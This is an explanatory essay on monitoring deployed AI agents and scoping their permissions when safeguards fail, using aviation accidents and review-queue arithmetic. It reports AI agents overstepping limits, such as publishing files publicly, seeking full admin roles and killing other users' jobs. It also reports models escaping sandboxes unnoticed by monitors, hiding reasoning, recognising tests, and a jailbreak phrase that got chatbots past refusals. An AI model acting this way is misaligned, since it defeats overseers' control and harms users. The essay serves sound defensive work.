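A monitor that checks only actions can also fail to keep up with newer models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2026 on a test in which models tried to escape a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach. The monitor checked the models' actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the research, reports that in the weakest of the simulated sandboxes, 45% of the escape attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 actually carried out succeeded without setting off an alert. The figure was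 below 15% for models that AISI had tested earlier.

Several details make the result less alarming. AISI tested a pre-release version with safeguards turned off, and the model refused to try in 64% of the runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. Even so, a company that had measured its monitor against an older model and then switched to a newer one would have been relying on an outdated figure.

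The same research gives reasons to expect more of this. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. Earlier models could do this only with problems that would take such a student about six minutes. When a model can do more without writing, a monitor has less to read. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. In the technical report on these tests, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

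A change of users can have the same effect as a change of model. Microsoft trained and tested its four main text filters in eight languages, including English, German and Chinese, and warns that quality might vary in others. If a company using one of these filters starts selling its product in Poland, the filter's average performance may drop on the first day, even though nobody has changed it.

A measured catch rate applies only to the model and kind of traffic it was measured on. When either changes, the company has to measure again to know whether the safeguard works.

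### Safeguards that someone knows how to defeat

After someone finds a jailbreak, as happened with Claude Fable 5, the classifier may still block ordinary harmful requests as well as before. It fails only against people who know the jailbreak, but it provides effectively no protection against them.

NPR's journalists found a mild case before the midterms when they asked five chatbots which candidates to vote for. All five declined. The journalists got around most of the refusals by writing that the user was "in a hurry", and after two or three prompts, four of the five listed candidates to consider. The refusals came at least partly from the models themselves rather than a separate safeguard, but the pattern is the same. Any reader could try the phrase once NPR published it, on the day before the election.

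Every system that AISI had tested by late 2025 could be bypassed in some way, according to the UK government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. A rule that counted a safeguard as failed whenever anyone could get past it would therefore be useless, because it would count none as working. But safeguards had become harder to bypass. AISI's testers needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak in one generation of models and several hours in the next, which the announcement describes as a roughly 40-fold improvement.

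The safety case by Clymer and colleagues also depends on effort, because its safeguards reduce risk by slowing attackers down. Suppose their imaginary developer assumed that evading the safeguards takes 90 days. If someone publishes a method that takes an hour, the safeguards no longer meet the condition on which the release depended. If a specialist finds a method that takes 80 days, they still nearly meet it. A company could define safeguards as "working" if evading them takes at least a set number of hours or days of skilled effort.

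The threshold would also have to depend on who knows the method. A jailbreak that the company's testers have found and kept to themselves is less dangerous than the same jailbreak posted on a public forum. But the company can't be sure nobody else has found it.

### Checks that run alongside the safeguard

The simplest health check is a heartbeat, a short signal that a program sends at fixed intervals to show that it is running. If the classifier sends one every ten seconds and three in a row don't arrive, the company knows within about half a minute that something is wrong. But a heartbeat shows only that the program is running, so a classifier that has loaded the wrong settings and approves everything can still send its heartbeats on time.

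The company can find gaps in coverage by comparing the number of actions the agent took with the number the monitor checked. If the agent took 10,412 actions in an hour and the monitor checked 10,020, then 392 went unchecked, and someone has to find out which ones. The count of actions taken must come from a source that does not depend on the monitor, such as the bank's record of payments. If both counts come from the same log, an action that bypasses the log is missing from both, and comparing them will not reveal it.

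Planted cases test whether the safeguard still detects harm. The company sends harmful requests or actions through the same route as real traffic, makes sure they can do no damage, and records how many the safeguard catches. Sending a few cases an hour from the user's end and following them all the way through would also reveal an outage or a gap on that route.

The number of cases determines how much the company learns. If the true miss rate is m and the cases are independent of one another, the chance that the safeguard catches all n of them is

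(1 − m)ⁿ

If a safeguard misses 1% of cases, the chance that it catches all 300 test cases is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and the chance is lower if it misses more. So if it does catch all 300, the company can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. After n cases without a miss, the upper limit on the miss rate at this confidence level is about 3/n. The limit is therefore about 10% after 30 cases, and getting it down to 0.1% takes around 3,000. A single miss among the 300 raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

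The company also wants to know quickly when performance drops, without constant false alarms. Suppose a classifier normally misses 1% of harmful requests, and the company plants 20 test cases an hour. If a single miss triggers the alarm, there will be false alarms in about 18% of hours. If the alarm requires at least two misses in the same hour, that falls to 1.7% of hours, or about one false alarm every two and a half days. If the miss rate then rises to 10%, the alarm has a 61% chance of going off each hour, and the average wait is less than two hours. If the rate rises only to 3%, the chance is 12% an hour and the average wait is about eight hours. Planting more cases shortens the wait, but smaller declines still take longer to detect.

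This arithmetic depends on the planted cases being independent and resembling real harmful traffic. Three hundred rewordings of one question about poisonous gas are closer to one independent case than to 300. The company can better meet both conditions by drawing cases from many subjects, languages and styles, and by adding new ones from real incidents.

Varying the planted cases does not solve the problem of attackers who adapt. A miss rate of 1% is an average over the cases the company planted, and an attacker has no reason to send average requests. He can try one wording after another, and if each has an independent 1% chance of getting through, a hundred attempts give him a 63% chance of at least one success. Once he finds a wording that works, he can reuse it, and his success rate may be close to 100% while the miss rate on the planted cases stays at 1%.

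Companies therefore also need red-teaming, in which testers attack the safeguards as a determined outsider would, changing methods when one fails. Red-teaming measures how much effort it takes to break a safeguard, which planted cases cannot. But it is slow, and it gives no neat confidence limit because a team that finds nothing in a week may have lacked the right idea. It also has to be frequent, because if skilled testers can find a universal jailbreak in several hours, a company that holds one exercise every three months could be vulnerable for most of that time.

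Another difficulty arises when the model under test can recognise the test. Suppose the company wants to see whether its monitor would stop the agent from sending money to the wrong account, and sets up a situation that tempts the agent to do it. If the agent suspects a test, it may behave well, and the monitor has nothing to catch. In AISI's tests, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 from before its release considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, as reported in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). (An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.)

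Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence when the model probably knew it was a test. The 96% does not measure how often behaviour changed, because a model can suspect a test and still act as it otherwise would. But AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are monitored. In an earlier evaluation, two other Claude models did not try to sabotage safety research of their own accord, but AISI likewise could not rule out that awareness of the test had affected the result.

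The company can avoid part of this problem by feeding the monitor a recording of harmful actions and checking whether it raises an alert. The result then doesn't depend on how the agent behaves during the test. But a new model may misbehave in subtler ways than the one in the recording, and the rise from under 15% to 45% in AISI's sandbox suggests that this is a real concern.

### A warning that stayed silent

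The crash of Spanair flight 5022 at Madrid on August 20, 2008 shows how hard it can be to tell which safeguards work, even in an industry with good equipment lists and trained mechanics. The MD-82 stalled seconds after takeoff and hit the ground, killing 154 of the 172 people on board. About half an hour before the crash, mechanics had deferred a repair under the minimum equipment list.

According to CIAIAC's *Report A-032/2008* (2011), the official investigation by Spain's civil aviation accident commission, the crew had already been cleared for takeoff when they noticed that the reading from the outside air temperature probe had reached 104 °C. They left the runway and taxied back to a parking stand, where mechanics found that the probe's heater, which protects it from ice, was drawing power on the ground.

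One of the mechanics checked the list, as did his supervisor. It permitted flight with the heater inoperative as long as no icing was forecast. The mechanics pulled the heater's circuit breaker to cut its power, put an "inoperative" label on the temperature display and recorded the fault in category C, which gave the airline ten days to repair it. Spanair had authorised a swap to another available aircraft, but the crew had decided to wait for the mechanics' verdict.

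The crew then prepared for departure a second time, well behind schedule. They did not extend the flaps and slats, the movable wing surfaces that provide extra lift at low speed. The flaps had been at 11 degrees on the first taxi but were at zero on the second. The after-start checklist includes an item for them, but at that moment the captain asked the first officer to request permission to taxi, and they skipped the item. Later checks did not catch the mistake.

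The MD-82 has a safeguard for this error, a takeoff warning system that should sound if the crew begins the takeoff with the wings in the wrong configuration. The cockpit recorder picked up no sound from it during the takeoff run.

CIAIAC found that the crew lost control because the aircraft stalled, and that it stalled because the flaps and slats were not extended. It also found that the crew had not used the checklists properly and did not recognise the stall warnings after takeoff. It named the failure of the takeoff warning as a contributing factor, but could not reliably establish why the warning had failed.

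Suspicion fell on a relay called R2-5, part of the system that senses whether the aircraft is on the ground or in the air. In the forum thread *Spanair accident at Madrid*, an anonymous commenter argued that the heater gets power only when this relay is in its "air" position, and that the takeoff warning would also fail in that position. If so, the hot probe was a symptom of a fault that had also disabled the warning, and pulling the breaker removed the symptom. The explanation fits the events, but CIAIAC, which had the relay analysed three times between June 2009 and March 2011, still concluded that the cause of the warning's failure was uncertain. The evidence does not show that the deferred repair and the failed warning had the same cause, much less that the deferral brought down the aircraft.

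COPAC, Spain's professional college of airline pilots, published *Revisión Independiente Informe CIAIAC A-032/2008* (2012) to correct aspects of the report that it believed led readers to misinterpret the conclusions.

Whatever happened to the relay, the decision at the parking stand had a weakness. The list's entry covered a heater that does not heat, and its remedy was to stay out of ice. The mechanics had a heater that was on when it should have been off. Once they cut its power, the heater matched the entry and the condition about ice then fit, but that condition did not require anyone to find out why the heater had been on.

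Silence from the takeoff warning could also mean either that the wings were set correctly or that the warning was broken, and only a deliberate test could distinguish the two. Euroresidentes' *Spanair did not apply routine safety checks on warning systems*, a press summary of the preliminary report, adds that the manufacturer recommended testing the system at the start of the day and again at stopovers. Spanair required the test only once a day or when both pilots changed. The same two pilots had flown in from Barcelona that morning, so under Spanair's rule they would have tested the warning there and did not have to repeat the test in Madrid.

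The company with one agent could face a similar problem. Suppose its classifier starts rejecting harmless requests after a software update, so an engineer switches it off and applies the restrictions that the scope rule sets for a missing classifier. Those restrictions may rely on the action monitor, which has raised no alerts all day. The update may have broken the monitor too, so the engineer should test it with a few planted cases before relying on it.

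## Which permissions to withdraw when a safeguard fails

After an engineer switches off a faulty classifier and confirms with planted cases that the action monitor still works, they need to know what the agent may do until the classifier is back. A scope rule settles this in advance if it covers every combination of failures and does not contradict itself. Writing the rule in simple notation makes both conditions easy to check.

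### The rule as a function

Let S be the set of all safeguards and W the set of those that are working. A permission combines a task, a degree of autonomy and a group of users, such as "issue refunds, with a reviewer approving each one, to signed-in customers". A permitted scope is a set of permissions. The scope rule is a function f that gives a permitted scope f(W) for every W, under two conditions:

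If W ⊆ W′, then f(W) ⊆ f(W′).

If nobody has written an entry for W, then f(W) = f(∅).

The first condition means that losing a safeguard never enlarges the scope. A company could easily break it under pressure. If the reviewers are off sick and refunds pile up, a manager may be tempted to let the agent approve refunds that used to need a reviewer. (Permission to act alone includes permission to act with approval, so a change from acting alone to acting with approval is a reduction.)

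The second condition gives any unlisted combination of working safeguards the smallest scope, the one used when no safeguards work. Aviation has the same default, since any item not on the minimum equipment list has to work.

The rule that a missing entry defaults to the smallest scope can conflict with the rule that a safeguard's failure must never add a permission. Suppose a company writes an entry that lets the agent edit code when only the monitor works, but forgets to write one for when the monitor and the classifier both work. The agent then may not edit code while both work, but gains that permission if the classifier fails. So a company that permits more than the minimum for one combination of working safeguards also needs an entry for every combination that adds safeguards to it.

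It is easier to start from the permissions. For each permission p, the company lists the safeguards that p needs, R(p), and the scope is then

f(W) = { p : R(p) ⊆ W }

The agent keeps each permission whose required safeguards are all working. Losing a safeguard can therefore only remove permissions, and the rule covers every combination of working and failed safeguards. Ten safeguards have 1,024 such combinations, but a company that grants 20 permissions needs to write only 20 lines, each listing the safeguards that one permission requires. A permission that nobody has analysed requires every safeguard by default. If one safeguard can substitute for another, the company can list several sufficient sets of safeguards for the same permission and require every safeguard in at least one set to be working.

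Something other than the agent has to enforce the reduced permissions. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes a design in which a specification separate from the agent defines the permitted behaviour, called a behavioral envelope. One program coordinates the tasks and controls how the permissions change, and another sits between the agent and its tools and checks the interactions that matter. A company could prepare one envelope for each permitted scope and switch between them when a safeguard fails.

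### What each entry has to show

The formula guarantees consistency, but it is only as good as the lists of needed safeguards. For each remaining permission, the company should identify the harm that the lost safeguard used to prevent. It should keep the permission only if that harm can no longer arise or something that still works prevents it.

Suppose someone proposes letting the agent keep issuing refunds of up to $50 while the action monitor is down. The limit makes each mistake smaller, but a faulty agent that issues a thousand $50 refunds still loses $50,000. The permission therefore also needs a limit on the total refunded each day. If the monitor normally keeps track of that total, the payment software has to do so during the outage.

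Dependencies between safeguards are easy to miss. The company's reviewers handle whatever the classifier or the monitor flags. If both of those fail, the reviewers receive nothing, which can look the same as a day with nothing to flag. Even though the reviewers are available, they no longer protect anything unless the company changes what it sends them. If the reviewers are away instead, flags pile up unread, so the company has to automatically block whatever the classifier or the monitor flags.

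### Removing tasks

An agent without access to the payment system can't send money, even if it misbehaves or someone manipulates it. This makes removing a tool the most dependable restriction, provided that the company revokes the access rather than just telling the agent not to use the tool.

*Permission modes*, part of Anthropic's documentation for the coding agent Claude Code, describes an auto mode in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. If the user writes "don't push" in the conversation, the classifier blocks the agent from sending code to a shared repository. But the classifier rereads the conversation at each check, so it can stop enforcing the instruction if the software shortens a long conversation and drops that message. For a hard guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, a setting that blocks an action in every mode.

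Removing a tool may not prevent a harm if the agent can cause it with another tool. An agent that can't issue refunds but can edit the company's code might change the program that issues them. Deny rules have similar gaps. Anthropic warns that when Claude Code calls its tools through programs it writes, it can run shell commands in forms that the rules don't match.

Topics are harder to withdraw than tools because blocking a topic requires recognising it, which is usually the classifier's job. A company whose classifier has failed therefore can't enforce a ban on questions about chemistry. It can replace free-text chat with menus and forms, so that nobody can ask such a question. This prevents misuse through chat, but customers can no longer ask about problems that aren't on the menu.

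### Reducing autonomy

A company can let the agent keep a task but require a person to approve each action. This suits actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, because the check comes before the harm. The protection depends on how much attention the approver pays.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each worked through a coding task and approved or rejected the agent's commands. At some point the researchers replaced one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while the auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught only six commands that the classifier allowed, so the two together would have caught 943 (89.6%), hardly more than the classifier alone.

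The testers were not working on their own projects and may have cared less than real users would. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. But its usage data suggest the same habit, since users approve 97% of individual prompts, though they reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. A rejected plan isn't necessarily dangerous, but people seem to examine plans more closely than single commands. A company that requires approval after a failure might do better to ask for a few decisions about whole tasks than hundreds about single steps.

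Shortening an agent's runs also reduces its autonomy. For example, the agent might have to stop after 20 actions until someone has reviewed them as a group. This limits harm that builds up gradually, including from sequences in which each step looks acceptable alone. It doesn't prevent a single harmful action early in the run, such as a bad payment.

Read-only access prevents the agent from changing anything, but not from revealing what it reads. An agent that can look up customer records and chat with customers can still give one customer another's address. Enforcing read-only access may also require a check. In Claude Code's plan mode, for example, the agent proposes changes without editing the source code, but it runs shell commands to explore. Normally, the classifier or the user must approve any command that isn't on a built-in list of harmless ones.

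### Limiting users

A company can also let only its own staff, or people whose identity it has verified, use the agent. This mainly reduces deliberate misuse, because identified users are easier to trace and have more to lose. Stolen accounts and dishonest employees remain risks, and the restriction does little about the agent's own mistakes.

Anthropic describes three such mistakes that auto mode stopped during use by the company's own staff. In one, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, so Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, someone asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to get a role with full administrative control. In the third, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have ended other people's training jobs. None of these users meant any harm, so verifying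 them would not have helped.

Limiting users is therefore a reasonable response when a misuse classifier fails, but a poor one when an action monitor fails.

### The table for the company with one agent

When all three safeguards work, the company's agent chats freely with customers, edits code when engineers ask, and issues refunds on its own. The table below covers the other seven combinations of working and failed safeguards. The example is invented, and another company might reasonably decide some entries differently.

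| Failed safeguard | Permitted scope | Compensating step | Who may lift the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Customers use menus and forms only. The agent processes refund forms and edits code alone. | Staff answer questions that the menus don't cover | Safety engineer on duty, after the classifier passes planted cases |
| Action monitor | Customers chat freely. The agent proposes code changes and refunds but carries out neither. | An engineer applies each code change, and a reviewer checks each refund against the order before issuing it | Head of security, after planted cases and a match between actions taken and actions checked |
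| Human review | Customers chat freely. The agent edits code alone and refunds up to $50, only to the card that paid. | Every flag becomes a block, and the payment software enforces the limit and a daily total | Manager of the review team, once the reviewers have cleared the waiting cases |
| Classifier and monitor | The agent is off. Customers see prewritten answers. | Staff handle refunds by hand | Heads of safety and security together |
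| Classifier and human review | Customers use menus and forms to look up orders. The agent proposes code changes. No refunds. | An engineer applies each code change, and refund forms wait in a queue | Head of safety |
| Monitor and human review | Signed-in customers chat with an agent that has no tools. The agent proposes code changes. No refunds. | Every flag becomes a block, an engineer applies each code change, and refund requests wait | Head of security |
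| All three, or any state not listed | The agent is off. Customers see prewritten answers. | A notice explains that refunds will be late | Heads of safety and security together |

When only the classifier fails, the agent can still edit code because the engineers are employees and the monitor tracks every command. Allowing this means accepting a small risk that an engineer asks for something harmful. Refunds can continue because customers now submit a form with no free text in which to hide a jailbreak, and the monitor checks the payment.

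When only the monitor fails, people have to do its work. The misuse classifier can't, because it wouldn't recognise an order to pay the wrong account as misuse. The table assigns code changes to engineers because a reviewer who is good at spotting fraudulent refunds may not be able to read code. The reviewer issues the refund from the order record rather than the agent's summary, which may repeat the agent's mistake.

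When two safeguards are down, the entries are stricter than the test alone would require, because the company, like an airline, also has to consider the next failure. For instance, with only the monitor left, the agent could arguably keep issuing small refunds, but if the monitor then got worse without anyone noticing, those refunds would go unchecked.

The last row covers states the company did not foresee, such as a monitor that checks code changes but not payments. The company can add a row for such a state later, when it is not under time pressure.

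Software can impose all of these restrictions automatically, within seconds of a failed health check. Only a person may lift them, and in every row that person is someone other than the sales manager whose customers are waiting. A false alarm therefore interrupts some service, but the system would return to normal operation by mistake only if someone who had seen the evidence deliberately lifted the restrictions.

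### Agents in the middle of a task

A minimum equipment list stops applying at takeoff because a crew in the air can't decline to fly. An agent halfway through a task is in a similar position. Suppose it handles a refund by sending the payment, recording it in the order file and emailing the customer. If the monitor fails and the company shuts the agent down after it sends the payment but before it records it, the order will still look unrefunded, and whoever picks it up next may send the refund again.

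This problem arises on a small scale in Claude Code when a connection drops partway through a response. Anthropic explains that resending the whole request could run the same commands twice, so the software keeps the parts the agent completed and warns the user that the rest may be missing.

Designers of automated vehicles call the conditions a driving system is built for, such as certain roads, speeds and weather, its operational design domain. If a robotaxi built for dry city streets runs into heavy snow, or loses a sensor it needs, it has to reach a minimal risk condition rather than just switch off at 40 miles an hour. This is a stable stopped state that makes a crash less likely, such as being parked on the shoulder. Cars with less automation ask the driver to take over, while those with more have to manage the stop without help.

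A self-driving car's operational design domain corresponds to an AI agent's permitted scope, and its minimal risk condition corresponds to a safe stopping point in the agent's task. A car that stops in a fast lane may be hit by another car, so its makers have to plan where it stops as well as when. An AI company has more to plan, because each kind of task has its own safe stopping points. An agent handling a refund can stop safely before it makes the payment or after it records the refund. An agent changing a database may be able to stop safely only before it starts the change or after it finishes.

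When a safeguard fails, the company can refuse new tasks at once and bring the running ones to their nearest safe stopping point. Where possible, ordinary software should bring them to that point. For example, a short program can compare the bank's list of payments with the order files and fill in the missing records without the agent's help. If only the agent can finish the job, a person should approve each remaining step.

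The argument against any grace period is that someone may have hijacked the agent, or the agent may have disabled the monitor itself, and the company should not give it a few more minutes to act unmonitored. In that case an abrupt stop is better, even though staff will have to clean up the half-finished work. A scope rule can specify in advance an orderly stop for an ordinary outage and an immediate stop if there is any sign that the agent or an attacker caused the failure.

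A restriction also has to reach agents that are already running. Administrators can turn off Claude Code's auto mode for a whole organisation, but before version 2.1.251, a session already in auto mode stayed in it until the session ended. In current versions, the session leaves auto mode as soon as it receives the setting. Restrictions also have to cover agents started by other agents. Claude Code's auto mode applies the same block and allow rules to these helpers as to the agent that started them, and it ignores any permission mode in a helper's own settings.

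A company's permission settings don't control agents that belong to someone else. Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation can act on every agent in a system if it governs them all, but not if it shares the environment with others. For example, if a company's agent has already asked a courier's agent to collect a parcel, the company can stop its own agent and send a cancellation, but it can't stop the courier's agent.

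### Earlier proposals for restricting deployed models

In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) drew on incident response in fields such as cybersecurity to describe measures a developer could take after releasing a model, up to emergency shutdown. They had in mind models that are very dangerous at release or become so later. They wanted developers to prepare the measures in advance and to establish with downstream users that such corrections are allowed, so that a restriction would not break a promise. Like a scope rule, their framework applies only where someone upstream controls access to the model.

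The trigger in their framework is a discovery about the model or how people use it. A crashed classifier is a different event, because the model hasn't changed. A scope rule adds a trigger that the company can often detect in minutes, without first establishing that the model is dangerous.

Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, found that Chinese regulations required pre-deployment assessments and incident reports, but that emergency preparedness measures remained underdeveloped. They proposed safety policies that developers would commit to in advance.

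The 2026 Singapore Consensus describes companies relaxing approval requirements as agents prove reliable. This is compatible with a scope rule if both assume the same safeguards are working. An agent's good record is evidence about the agent together with the safeguards in place at the time. If an agent issued 10,000 refunds without a serious error while a monitor stopped the bad ones, that record is much weaker evidence of how the agent would perform alone. A company that relaxed approval requirements because of such a record should restore them when the monitor fails.

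### What coding agents do when the approving classifier fails

Claude Code already has something close to a scope rule for a single safeguard. In auto mode, the agent may read files and make most edits in its working directory without review. Fixed rules cover some other actions, and a classifier reviews nearly everything else, mainly shell commands and network requests. By default, the classifier blocks actions such as deploying to live systems, deleting cloud storage in bulk and sending sensitive data externally.

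If the classifier is overloaded, times out or can't be reached, the action does not run. Anthropic advises users to try again after a few seconds and, if that keeps failing, to continue with read-only tasks and return to the blocked action later. This response passes the test for an entry because read-only tasks never needed the classifier.

In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now review the agent's actions. If the server returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action, and after ten responses in a row without a verdict, it ends the agent's current turn. Before version 2.1.280, it denied the actions but didn't end the turn, so an agent could keep making requests that couldn't be reviewed.

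Claude Code responds differently when the classifier works but keeps blocking. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user has to approve actions instead. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the blocked action. Anthropic justifies this design by saying that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. That is plausible, but the design leaves the decision to the person who most wants the work to continue, and most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command. A user who has just seen three blocks may be more careful than the testers were, but the experiment did not test this.

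If the agent is running unattended, there may be nobody to ask about a blocked action. The action then does not run, but the agent continues with other work, no matter how many of its actions have been blocked.

OpenAI's coding agent Codex normally works in a sandbox. When Auto-review is on, a second agent decides on requests to go beyond the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex ends the turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. OpenAI explains in a research post that one purpose of this limit is to make the agent less likely to game the reviewer. Codex handles timeouts separately from denials, and the agent receives a message that a timeout alone does not prove an action unsafe.

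A run of denials is informative because denials are rare. The reviewer approves about 99% of requests, so if each decision were independent, the chance that it would deny three given requests in a row would be one in a million. When this happens, either the agent keeps trying to do something it should not do, or the reviewer is wrongly rejecting harmless requests, and stopping makes sense in both cases.

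OpenAI reports that Codex sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than in manual mode. If a company's scope rule replaces a failed reviewer with human approval, the company has to expect these stops to increase on that scale unless it also removes tasks.

### Alaska Airlines flight 1282

A restriction can also be useful for a reason nobody had in mind. On January 5, 2024, an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 was climbing out of Portland, Oregon, when a door plug, a panel that fills an unused emergency exit, blew out at about 14,830 feet. The cabin lost pressure. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries, and the crew landed safely about 14 minutes later.

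A warning light for a fault in the aircraft's automatic pressure control had come on during flights on December 7, January 3 and January 4. According to the final report of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the airline had already barred the aircraft from certain extended-range flights so that it would be near a maintenance base if the light came on again. The airline had also deferred the repair of a fuel pump under its minimum equipment list, which separately ruled out extended-range flights.

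The investigators found no evidence that the warning lights were early signs of a loose door plug, or that the airline had partly noticed the danger. The lights probably came on because of intermittent microchip failures in the aircraft's two pressure controllers. Flight data existed for the two most recent events, and both times the standby controller took over as designed and the cabin pressure stayed normal. The plug blew out because four bolts were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened it so that others could repair some rivets, and nobody put the bolts back. According to NTSB's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282*, the probable cause was Boeing's failure to give its staff adequate training, guidance and oversight for such work.

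The investigators could not rule out a small leak. The plug had moved gradually upward over earlier flights, and the pressure system might have replaced any air escaping around it without leaving a trace in the data. But the possibility of a leak is not evidence that one caused the warnings.

The restriction may still have mattered. The Little Apple Post (2025) quotes NTSB board member J. Todd Inman, who argued that the accident would have been worse over the ocean, far from land. He said the fuel pump was the reason for the restriction and that the airline had gone beyond FAA requirements. This is consistent with the final report, since an airline's own equipment list may be stricter than the FAA's master list.

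Keeping the aircraft near land limited how bad almost any failure could become, including one that nobody suspected, though it did nothing to hold the plug in place. A narrow restriction, such as avoiding ice when the wing heating is broken, protects only against the fault that prompted it. Similarly, when an AI company can't explain a safeguard's warning, it may do better to reduce the agent's access generally than to block only the action that triggered the warning. However, one accident is weak evidence for a general policy, and broad restrictions block more useful work.

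The two restrictions on the aircraft also overlapped. If mechanics had replaced the fuel pump that morning, the airline would still have had reason to keep the aircraft near a maintenance base. Likewise, an AI agent under several restrictions may do only what all of them allow, and repairing one safeguard lifts only the restriction tied to it.

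## When human reviewers cannot keep up

The company's scope table lists human review as either working or failed, but a team of reviewers usually fails gradually. Classifiers often stop scoring all cases at once because the program crashes. Reviewers fall ill or get tired a few at a time, while the rest keep approving and refusing cases. The queue gets longer, or each case gets less attention. Reid and colleagues include oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures they examine in systems with many agents. To anticipate overload, a company has to measure how much work its reviewers can do and how much they are getting.

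### The arithmetic of a review queue

A team's capacity is the number of cases it can properly review in an hour. Its load is the number that arrive in an hour. Utilization is load divided by capacity, and the backlog is the number of cases waiting.

Suppose the company's classifier and monitor flag 600 actions an hour, and a proper review takes four minutes. That makes 2,400 minutes of work an hour, enough to occupy 40 reviewers working without a pause. The company has 50 reviewers, who could finish 750 cases an hour, so utilization is 80%. The spare fifth of their time lets them handle busy spells, take breaks, or consult each other.

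One morning, 15 of the 50 reviewers are off with flu. The other 35 can finish only 525 cases an hour, and the backlog grows by 75 an hour. After an eight-hour shift, 600 cases are waiting, and a newly flagged one will wait about 70 minutes. Even if all 50 reviewers are back the next day, they can finish only 150 more cases an hour than arrive, so they need four hours to clear the backlog.

To bring the 35 reviewers back to 80% utilization, the company has to cut flagged work by 30%, to 420 actions an hour. A smaller cut, to 525, would match the load to the team's capacity on average, but cases arrive unevenly, and a team with no spare time can't reliably catch up after a busy spell.

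Waiting times therefore rise steeply well before utilization reaches 100%. For a single reviewer, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait before a review starts as

s · u / (1 − u)

where s is the average time per case and u is utilization. As u approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero and the wait grows without limit. The table below applies this formula to a reviewer who takes four minutes per case, and the equivalent formula to 50 reviewers who share one queue.

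| Utilization | Average wait, one reviewer | Average wait, team of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 minutes | 2 seconds |
| 90% | 36 minutes | 17 seconds |
| 95% | 76 minutes | 1 minute |
| 99% | 6.6 hours | 7 minutes |

In a large team, someone is nearly always about to finish a case, so waits stay short until the team is almost full. This makes waiting time a poor early warning of overload. At 95% utilization, the average wait is still only a minute, but three absences would be enough to start a backlog that keeps growing. The company should watch utilization instead. It should also be careful about dividing the team into specialists. If only one reviewer can judge database changes, the middle column gives the waits for those changes.

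Both formulas assume that cases arrive independently. A faulty software update could cause the agent to make the same doubtful move in hundreds of conversations at once, and the waits would then be much longer.

### Five responses to a shortage of reviewers

The company can cut the incoming work, delay actions, review only a sample, review faster, or hand some of the reviewing to an AI system. These options differ in what the company gives up and in whether anyone would notice the loss.

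| Response | What happens with 35 reviewers | Is the loss visible? |
|---|---|---|
| Cut incoming work | The agent does less, so only 420 actions an hour need review | Yes, customers miss the service |
| Delay actions | All 600 wait their turn, and the backlog grows by 75 an hour | Yes, waits get longer |
| Review a sample | Reviewers check 420, and 180 go ahead unchecked | Only if the records mark the 180 as unchecked |
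| Review faster | Each case gets 2.8 minutes instead of four | No, all 600 still count as reviewed |
| Hand review to AI | An AI reviewer decides 180 of the cases | Only if the company counts and tests AI reviews separately |

Cutting the incoming work is the only response that keeps both the standard and the speed of review for everything the agent still does. The cut has to come from restricting what the agent may do, for example by no longer letting it issue the kind of refund that causes the most flags. An engineer could also get from 600 flags an hour to 420 by raising the score at which the classifier flags an action, and the queue would shrink by the same amount. But the agent would be doing exactly what it did before, and 180 doubtful actions an hour would go ahead without review.

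Delay is acceptable if the action waits for its review and the wait does no harm. A refund, for example, can usually wait an hour. But if the software automatically approves cases that wait too long, an attacker could flood the queue with harmless requests that get flagged and hide a harmful one among them. The software should therefore refuse overdue cases.

Reviewing a sample of actions can reveal that something is going wrong, but it can't prevent every harmful action. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) calculates sample sizes for a related task, testing whether staff at AI companies understand work that AI did for them. If a quarter of the work would fail the check, 17 random checks give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, it takes 90 checks. Suppose that six of the 600 flagged actions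 in an hour are harmful. Reviewers who check 420 at random will probably see a harmful one within the hour, but on average 1.8 harmful actions an hour will still go through. Checking the largest payments first would prevent more of the damage, but the results would no longer measure how common harmful actions are.

Faster review hides the loss most completely. Reviewers who see a growing queue may speed up without anyone deciding that they should. If they cut the time per case by 30%, utilization returns to 80%, the backlog disappears, and every report shows that people reviewed all the flagged actions.

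Replacing people with an AI reviewer might improve matters. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, a classifier caught far more of them than paid testers did. Bodkin and colleagues argue, however, that in AI research, AI review is no substitute for human understanding until someone has proved it adequate. Under either view, the company can treat the AI reviewer as a different safeguard, test it before it is needed, and list it separately in the scope rule. This company's reviewers see only cases that a program has already flagged as doubtful, so a good average score on ordinary traffic would not show that an AI reviewer can handle them.

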